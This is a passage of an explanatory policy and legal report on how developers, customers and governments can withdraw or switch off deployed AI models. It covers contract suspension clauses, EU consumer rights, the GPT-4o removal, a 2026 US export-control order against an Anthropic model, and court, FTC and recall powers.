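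Partners follow their own retirement schedules, so a model can remain available through a partner after the developer retires it. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for retirement from its own API on June 15, 2026. A version of Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* that also covers Fable 5.1, released in September, still lists both models as deprecated, not retired, on Google Cloud. After an emergency withdrawal, the developer should therefore ask each partner to confirm that the model is no longer available, and should check this itself by sending test requests through each partner's service.

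### Models on a customer's own machines

Armies, intelligence agencies and some laboratories want to run models on machines with no internet connection. Google sells a version of Gemini for such machines. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research.

At a private installation that the developer can't reach remotely, the customer's staff have to stop the software, find the weights on every server, backup and test machine, and delete or lock them. To roll back, they also need an earlier version, either already on site or brought in on a disk. If the customer refuses, the developer can stop sending updates and go to court, but the model keeps running.

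The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might interfere with its models during a military operation. In March 2026, Anthropic responded that it had no means of remotely shutting off or altering Claude in the military's systems. A government would want this assurance from a supplier, but the same lack of control means that Anthropic couldn't quickly remove a dangerous version.

A developer could keep some control by encrypting the weights and supplying a key that expires. If the customer had to install a new key every 30 days, the developer could withdraw the model by withholding the next key. The model would stop after 15 days on average, and after 30 at most. A shorter period would speed up withdrawal, but a late key could then shut down a working system. Customers who buy a private installation to be independent of the supplier may reject expiring keys altogether.

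Customers can also lose track of their own copies. AWS recommends that organisations wanting to restrict DeepSeek's models search their activity logs for any model set up with "deepseek" in its file location. This search is quick but misses renamed copies. A customer that records each installation when it is made won't have to rely on it in an emergency.

### What the contracts allow

Developers' standard contracts make a fast withdrawal easy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets the company suspend any part of its service if it reasonably believes that "there is a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Anthropic may also suspend service if the customer breaks certain rules, the law prohibits the service, providing it would become much more expensive, or a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs. Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer in writing.

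The export-control order of June 2026 falls under the ground for legal prohibition. A voluntary withdrawal to protect the public would be harder to justify under the clause, which covers risks to the service but doesn't mention risks the service poses to others. Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak is an attack on the service. Ending the whole contract takes 30 days' notice, but Anthropic can end it immediately if the law prohibits the service.

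Customers also have a duty not to give anyone access to Claude where US law prohibits it. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running in June, a company that offered it to foreign users in its own product could have broken both the order and its contract.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows a suspension when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or when necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency". OpenAI will try to warn customers first but may act "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary". Unlike Anthropic, it promises to try to keep an emergency suspension narrow.

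If OpenAI updates a service in a way that materially reduces what it can do, the customer has five business days after being notified to give 30 days' notice of leaving. Leaving could be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends early, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The agreement doesn't make clear whether leaving because of a worse model counts, so a large customer should settle this before signing.

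AWS's notice periods are longer, but they apply to planned retirement. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, most customers get six months' notice and some get 45 days. AWS then removes the model from all Regions, and customers have to switch to another model themselves because "migration will not happen automatically". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement policy instead.

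On Bedrock, the company with the contractual right to suspend a model may not be the one that runs it. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and Anthropic's terms there contain the same suspension clause. Those terms don't cover AWS's obligations to Anthropic, such as how quickly AWS must act on a suspension request. A developer needs a separate agreement with the cloud company that sets a deadline for acting on requests and names a contact who can be reached at night.

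Customers have little chance of recovering losses caused by a suspension. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, limit other damages to the previous 12 months' fees, and rule out any liability for the consequences of a suspension. A company that pays Anthropic $2 million a year and loses $5 million in sales because of a suspension would probably recover nothing. OpenAI's limits are similar but don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

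OpenAI's fees are generally non-refundable, and under its *Service Credit Terms* it may suspend or cancel a prepaid balance along with the service. One exception is that OpenAI refunds any unused prepaid amount if it has to end a service over a copyright or similar claim because it can't replace or license the disputed part.

Some customers negotiate an uptime guarantee, which sets the share of the time a service must work. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly nineteen days, but a guarantee might not have applied, because the rest of Anthropic's service was working. Even when a guarantee applies, the customer usually gets only a credit towards later bills.

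These terms are good for public safety, because a developer that feared large claims would hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model. But they leave customers with most of the cost of a mistaken withdrawal. A developer could promise refunds for unused prepaid service and still withdraw a model almost as quickly, since the refunds would be small compared with customers' other losses.

### Consumer rights in the European Union

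People who buy a subscription for private use have stronger rights in the EU. The main law is the Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770), which each member state has written into its national law. It covers paid digital services and many free ones that collect personal data, but not contracts between businesses.

A company that provides a service over time must keep it up to the standard that the contract and the law require. It may make changes beyond this only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge and can get a refund for any prepaid period not yet used. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer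 keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

Under these rules, a developer would not normally have to wait before rolling back a faulty update, because it is restoring the standard it owes its users. It would probably have to give notice before removing a popular model because the next one is cheaper to run, if users lost something important. Nobody has settled how much worse the new model's answers must be to count as such a loss, and a change of tone is harder to assess than a missing feature.

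When a service ends completely, the EU's older directive on unfair contract terms is also relevant, because it lists as potentially unfair a term that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds. A dangerous fault or a government order would probably count as serious grounds. When events beyond a company's control prevent it from supplying a service, the 2019 directive leaves the consequences to national law, so two subscribers in different EU countries could have different rights after the same withdrawal.

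### GPT-4o in August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept it, but ChatGPT users lost it without a transition period. Many complained that the new model was colder or disrupted work they had built around the old one. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the new model seem worse on its first day.

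OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day that Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. By August 12, the model was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for free ones. Altman admitted that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake and promised plenty of notice before any later removal. For European subscribers, the partial return resembled the exception in the 2019 directive, because they could keep the old version at no extra cost.

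OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly partly because it was still running the model for API customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Two weeks is enough to export some conversations and try another model, but a business would need longer to test a replacement properly.

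### The US government's phase-out of Claude

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump announced on Truth Social that all federal agencies must immediately stop using the company's technology, but he allowed agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Anthropic could keep serving his department for up to six months so that the department could move to another supplier in an orderly way. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the department and its partners as no longer able to use Anthropic's products, but omits this transition period.

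Some civilian agencies switched within days. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model almost a year old. The military had built Claude into classified systems, where replacing it was harder. An internal Pentagon memo in March reportedly set a 180-day limit and allowed exemptions for critical work with no workable alternative.

Officials thought they needed six months to stop using a model they relied on themselves. The case doesn't show whether that would have been enough, because a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government-wide ban on March 26. In June, the Commerce Department allowed Fable 5's users no transition period. The cases aren't equivalent, because officials considered Fable 5 an immediate danger and it was only three days old. But a hospital or power company that depends on a model may need as much time as the Pentagon.

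### When the withdrawal does the harm

In health care, a missing answer can be more dangerous than an obvious failure. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about dangerous combinations of medicines. If the software hides errors, withdrawing the model could stop the warnings without anyone noticing, and a nurse might take the empty screen to mean that a prescription is safe. If the software instead switches automatically to another model, the replacement may leave out an allergy that the original would have mentioned. The hospital can reduce both risks by displaying a clear notice when the model is unavailable or has changed.

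Security teams can lose a model in the middle of an attack, while they are using it to trace the intruder's route through records or check that a repair works. The attacker may continue with a different model. In an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Elly Rostoum agrees with the security professionals who signed the open letter that the June withdrawal hurt defenders, but she doesn't identify an attack that succeeded because of it.

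### What a dependent organisation should have ready

An organisation first needs a list of everything that depends on a model, including software it buys. The office automation service Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that automations built on Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Users had to replace the model in each one, though some may never have dealt with Anthropic directly. Notice can be short when a smaller company hosts the model. The standard notice period in DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* is 14 days.

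A dependent organisation needs a second supplier that is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. Buying Claude from both AWS and Google protects against a fault at one cloud company, but not against Anthropic withdrawing the model. Using a model from a second American developer would solve that problem, though one US order could still cover both developers. Rostoum warns allied governments about this dependence.

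Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies use open models they can own, or avoid the newest models. Running an open model on their own hardware protects customers from a remote shutdown, but they then have to watch for new faults and install the fixes themselves. They may also have to accept weaker performance.

An older model from the same developer is often the easiest fallback, but customers may have to keep using it to retain access. Once a model on Bedrock has a retirement date, AWS may remove a customer's access after 15 days of inactivity. A few test requests every week would avoid this. On Google Cloud, Anthropic's automatic fallback for blocked requests doesn't work, so customers have to write their own code to switch models.

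Anthropic advises customers to test replacement models well before a retirement date. Organisations should finish testing an emergency fallback before any such date is set, using their own cases and the instructions and tools that the fallback will use. Even if a model summarises 300 patient records without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. In a hospital that produces 400 summaries a day, that rate would mean about four serious errors daily, so staff should check the fallback's work more closely at first.

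Finally, the organisation needs a way to work without either model. If each of those 400 summaries takes a doctor ten minutes longer by hand, the hospital needs about 67 extra hours of work a day, or more than eight full-time staff. It probably can't find them overnight, so it should decide beforehand which patients need a summary and which can wait. Some work may have to stop. In Anthropic's announcement for Foundry, a customer in the nuclear industry claims to have finished a safety analysis in one day that would have taken 200 days of human work. The claim is from marketing material, but if it is even roughly right, the company could not replace the model with people during a short outage.

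A yearly drill would test all of this. Staff could block the main model for an afternoon, run the fallback for an hour, and then block that too. The drill would show which programs fail silently, whether the second supplier has enough capacity, and whether staff still know how to do the work by hand.

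## Export control as a power to switch off a model

Anthropic's contracts let it suspend a model when the law prohibits the service. In June 2026 the prohibition came from an order under export law, which the US Commerce Department can apply to a single company in a day. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers hosted models, and the only lawsuit over the order ended before a judge ruled.

### How an is-informed letter works

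The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these rules are public and apply to every exporter, but BIS can also send a single company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately.

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it binds anyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the export control regulations, exempts them from most of this procedure. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS uses is-informed letters to avoid the delay of rulemaking. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but S&P Global reports that Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress they don't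 have to approve is-informed letters.

BIS has mostly used the letters to control sales of chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes letters that required licences to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before BIS published a broader rule. Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

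A company that receives a letter can stop the exports or apply for a licence. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants for a specific export after reviewing it. Applying for each export suits a chip company with a few large customers, but a company with millions of users could not apply for a licence for each one. Anthropic instead regained permission by negotiating.

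The penalties Lutnick threatened could have been large. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can reach the greater of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction. These limits apply to each violation, and a popular service could commit thousands in a minute if every answer to a foreign user counted as one.

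### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the regulations at 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for any item they cover if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, in the 2018 Act at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to Dawn, an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

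The emerging-technology controls are meant for technologies identified through a process that the same section of the Act sets up, involving several departments and a period for public comment. There was no interagency review before the letter, so unless an earlier review had covered models like these, Anthropic could have argued that the department had skipped a required step.

Both provisions also apply only if other parts of export law control the model and count giving people access to it as exporting it.

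### Is a model controlled technology?

Export law covers knowledge, such as the design of a jet engine part, as well as goods. The 2018 Act defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, while the regulations use the word "required". To apply this definition to Fable 5, the department would need to identify the item that the model is necessary for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter doesn't do so. The regulations' definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and can hardly refer to modern AI.

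Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the definition best. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added some model weights to the list of controlled items in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June, but Lutnick did not rely on it.

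A control on weights would have helped little. It would not have affected Fable 5's users, who never received the weights, but it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak.

The department could argue instead that some of the model's answers are technology. Suppose the regulations restrict exports of a certain hacking tool, and Fable 5 explains to someone abroad how to build it. The answer might then be information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory, which Rozenshtein raises, is probably the government's best because the user clearly receives the answer.

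This theory covers only dangerous answers, and most people use a general-purpose model for harmless work. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning any type of answer. The theory could support an order to stop giving foreigners certain kinds of help. It could justify a total ban only if Anthropic had no reliable way to block that help, and the two sides disagreed about whether it had one.

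### Is answering a request a release?

When someone abroad uses a hosted model, only the request and the answer cross the border. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that letting someone abroad use software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the BIS website in late June 2026 and notes that companies across the industry had relied on them.

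For foreign people inside the United States, the test is whether the company has "released" the technology to them. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal something about the technology, so briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily count, and neither does potential access. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users never see its weights, source code or internal design.

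The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, a risk that Anthropic itself has often warned about. If a rival can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, each answer arguably reveals a little of the technology. Officials may have had this in mind, since Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* connects distillation with the disputed report of Chinese access to Mythos.

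The essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Releasing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but the regulations exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise shouldn't count as a release just because they could be used to distill the model.

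The comparison is inexact because someone distilling a model wants its abilities, doesn't need to recover the original weights, and can automate the requests. But distillation takes a huge number of requests, so the risk of it is a better reason to limit heavy users than to cut off a French engineer who asks ten questions a day.

The table applies the traditional reading of the law to different kinds of access, assuming that the model's weights are controlled technology.

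| Who gets access | What they receive | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in the United States who works with the weights | The weights | Probably |
| A data centre abroad that stores the model | A complete copy | Probably |
| A foreign user in the United States | Answers | Probably not |
| A user abroad | Answers | No, according to the BIS opinions |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | A complete copy | Probably not, because the regulations exempt published software |

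The last row reflects an exception for software that is already widely available. This seems a weak defence for Anthropic, because it had never published the weights of either model, though the essay considers the defence plausible. The exception matters more for open-weight models, so export control is least useful for the models that are hardest to withdraw.

If answering a request counted as a release, Anthropic's customers could be exporters too. For example, an American company might let a Canadian contractor use a coding tool that sends requests to Fable 5 in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for such indirect uses, including those by automated agents, and to keep records of when access ended.

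### Can the order cover every foreign person?

The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities were public evidence of the risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The government could argue that a user in any country might pass access on to China or Russia. BIS has used a similar argument for chips. In November 2026 it required licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it described as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But BIS singled out those five countries for a stated reason, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted a Canadian programmer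 in Toronto as strictly as a Russian military intelligence officer.

The worldwide restriction probably depends on the emerging-technology power, because that power is not limited to a list of countries. The missing interagency review is therefore a more serious problem for the government.

Even a worldwide export order doesn't bar Americans in the United States from using a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in June, but a company that develops one could obey a similar order without shutting the model off completely. It could keep serving its American customers, including any who misuse the model.

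### How much urgency matters

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, explains why she finds the government's position persuasive. Export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and a model that can find security flaws has both civilian and military uses. In her view, if officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreign attackers that ability, the cautious choice was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

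A jailbreak can spread in hours, and public consultation would take months and alert attackers. These are good reasons for a fast procedure, but they don't change the meaning of "export" or "release". A judge might trust officials to assess the danger and still conclude that export control law doesn't apply to answers from a hosted model.

The government therefore has a fairly strong case for restricting the weights and answers that explain how to build controlled items, but a weak case for restricting ordinary use by people in friendly countries. Rozenshtein described the legal framework as "plausible", but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. He also doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export.

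### Why sanctions law fits no better

The Treasury Department administers most US economic sanctions, many of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law covers more kinds of dealings than export law does, including transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the government wouldn't have to argue that a model's answer is a "release".

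But the Berman Amendment, a provision of the same Act, bars the president from using sanctions powers to control "informational materials", such as books and films. A model's answers are mostly text, so a company could argue that they are protected too. It is unclear whether a court would agree. The argument seems stronger for an explanation of a historical event, which resembles a page from a book, than for a working program for breaking into a bank, which is more like a tool.

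The Harvard Law Review essay finds two other difficulties. Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it might not be able to act as quickly. The government could also turn to a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to information technology, but that order was designed for imports. It also requires officials to identify particular countries or people as adversaries, which would be hard to do for every foreigner.

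### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The legal software company, which has developers in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on June 23, 2026, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a small company couldn't catch up after going without the newest model. Opus 4.8 was still available to Legion.

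Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reports.

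The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026), so the case set no precedent. A dispute over a future order could end the same way, because a government can withdraw a letter before a judge rules on it, and the company that received it may prefer to negotiate. During the lawsuit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution.

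The threat of another letter may also influence companies that have never received one. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. An executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary system for showing new models to officials up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary system. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules.

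Mayer Brown suggests a more open method. Once officials have decided which technical features make a model dangerous, BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category in the regulations, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. This would not settle whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### New rules and the Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill on remote use since before the Fable 5 order. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, mainly because Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips were renting them in foreign data centres. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalise violations, as it does for exports.

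The House version of the Remote Access Security Act defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network, including the internet or a cloud service. BIS could control such access if it found that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). For a hosted model, this would remove much of the argument about what counts as a release, but the government would still have to show that the model is an item covered by export law.

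The Senate version, from Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, may help less. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure services as too narrow. The brief is about rented chips, but a definition that excludes some rented computing might also exclude chatbots.

The bill is some evidence that the 2018 Act did not authorize the June order. McCormick's office stated in December 2025 that the Act "does not explicitly address remote access", and Congress would have less need to give BIS a new power if BIS already had it. But Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims, so a judge would probably give more weight to the text of the 2018 Act and to BIS's own opinions than to the bill.

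BIS did not wait for Congress before regulating chips further, and its new rule, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre starts using them for such customers. Here too, BIS can impose the requirement on a single company by informing it.

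The rule controls remote access by requiring a licence for the chips. BIS can do this because someone ships or transfers them, so it doesn't have to treat the computing service itself as an export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier also needs a licence if the remote access will be used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. But none of this makes Anthropic an exporter when it answers a question from a user in Toronto. BIS would now need an is-informed letter or a new entry to control model weights, because the earlier entry is gone.

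BIS also claims that a rule from October 2023 already prohibited much of this renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the rule never expressly mentioned computing services and that companies had reasonably thought the practice was legal. BIS's claim suggests that it may again interpret rules that don't mention remote access as covering it, as it did with Fable 5. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, whereas Anthropic had to comply immediately with the letter it received.

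By early December, the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

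## Other ways to compel a withdrawal in the United States

No federal law specifically lets an official order a dangerous AI model offline. Outside export control, officials have to go to court or use laws that Congress and the states wrote for other problems, such as false advertising and faulty cars. The table compares these routes with the emergency orders that some members of Congress want to authorize.

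| Route | Who acts | What they must show | Speed | Does it reach a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge, at the request of a government or private party | A probable win at trial and, usually, irreparable harm | Days at best, often months | Yes |
| FTC deletion order | The Federal Trade Commission, usually by settlement | Unlawful collection or use of data | Months to years | In principle |
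| Product recall | The regulator for that product | A dangerous defect in the product | Usually weeks to months | No, only a product that contains it |
| State frontier-AI law | The state's attorney general | A late report or another breach | Reports within hours or days, penalties much later | Yes, but only with reporting duties and fines |
| Proposed emergency order | The Commerce or Homeland Security Department | An imminent catastrophe or serious incident | Immediate | Yes, if Congress passes it |

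### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judges can grant two kinds before a trial. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. A federal judge can grant one without hearing the other side, but an order granted that way expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the end of the case.

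To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a party must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. A judge can't order a model offline just because it is dangerous, so the party also needs a legal claim and must show that the developer has probably broken the law.

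A federal injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the defendant break it. So a cloud company that kept serving a model for its developer after learning of the injunction could be in contempt of court.

Florida has asked a state court for an order of this kind against OpenAI. The state sued the company and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. He also wants ChatGPT to stop using first-person language.

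Even if the judge granted all of this, OpenAI could keep its existing models in service for adults. But Florida says the free version of ChatGPT doesn't check users' ages, so to enforce the ban on minors OpenAI might have to block many adults too, much as Anthropic had to block Americans in June.

Uthmeier argues that the state, unlike a private party, does not have to prove irreparable harm. Because Florida's consumer-protection law expressly allows injunctions, he says, the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success. Even if the court agrees, the state still has to connect the remedy to the violation. Misleading advertising is a good reason to order a company to change its advertising, but a much weaker reason to order it to stop developing models.

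The motion relies heavily on the industry's own warnings. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that AI companies have asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Such statements may help show that the technology is risky, but they don't show that OpenAI deceived anyone. They could also help OpenAI argue that it has been open about the risks.

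The case has moved slowly. The two sides first had to settle which court would hear it, and a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Three days before the motion was filed, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models. Its spokesperson said it would work with Florida on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

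Eight state attorneys general then sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. They want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. California sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. It claims that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public, and wants a judge to order changes, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

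Four nonprofits went further in a suit that asked a San Francisco court on November 12 to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits have to show that the companies harmed them, and they say they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that diverting resources can be enough under the state's unfair competition law. But the nonprofits would still need to persuade a judge to freeze much of an industry because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

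Courts can act faster when the question is narrower. A federal judge blocked the government-wide ban on Claude about four weeks after President Trump announced it. That is still slow compared with the June letter to Anthropic, which the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) says "makes a TRO look like a lengthy process". The article is wrong that there was no written order, but right about the speed.

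### Model deletion by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In several settlements, it has required companies to delete the data they obtained unlawfully and the models they built with it.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was an early example. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC finalized the order in May and gave the company 90 days to delete the models. Everalbum had already closed the app in August 2020.

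In March 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023, about three years after it had stopped using the system, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban applied only to Rite Aid, so other shops could continue to use similar systems.

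These cases take so long because the FTC has to investigate, build a case and negotiate. It then normally publishes a proposed administrative settlement for 30 days of public comment before making it final. If the company refuses to settle, litigation and appeals can take years. A small company that has already closed its app may give up its model easily, but a developer that has spent billions of dollars on one would probably fight the case.

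The grounds for deletion also have little to do with an emergency. The FTC ordered Everalbum and WW to delete models because of how the companies had obtained the data, which does not determine how dangerous a model is. A deletion order could in principle cover a general-purpose model (a later section explains what happens to versions derived from it), but it would be a poor way to stop an attack in progress.

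The FTC can act faster by asking a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction when it believes that a company is breaking or about to break a law it enforces. It regularly uses this power to stop suspected frauds and freeze the suspects' assets. The judge considers the FTC's chance of success and the public interest, and the FTC generally doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. To use this power against a model, the FTC would have to show that the developer was probably deceiving consumers or causing them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the benefits.

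### Recalls of products that contain a model

Regulators of physical products have stronger emergency powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to immediately stop distributing a medical device if there is a reasonable probability that it will cause serious harm or death. The company can then have an informal hearing within 10 days, after which the FDA can extend the order to a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect after it investigates and gives the manufacturer a chance to respond. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to hold a hearing before ordering a recall, but it can ask a federal court to act against an imminent hazard.

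These powers depend on what a product is for. Software sold for detecting tumours is a medical device, but a general chatbot that can discuss tumours usually isn't. If a scanner used Fable 5 to interpret images and missed cancers, the FDA could order the scanner's manufacturer to stop selling it. Programmers could keep using Fable 5, because the FDA has no authority over the model itself. This narrow reach is an advantage when the model is dangerous only in that scanner. If the model is dangerous everywhere, each regulator would have to find and act on the products under its authority, and some products would fall under no regulator.

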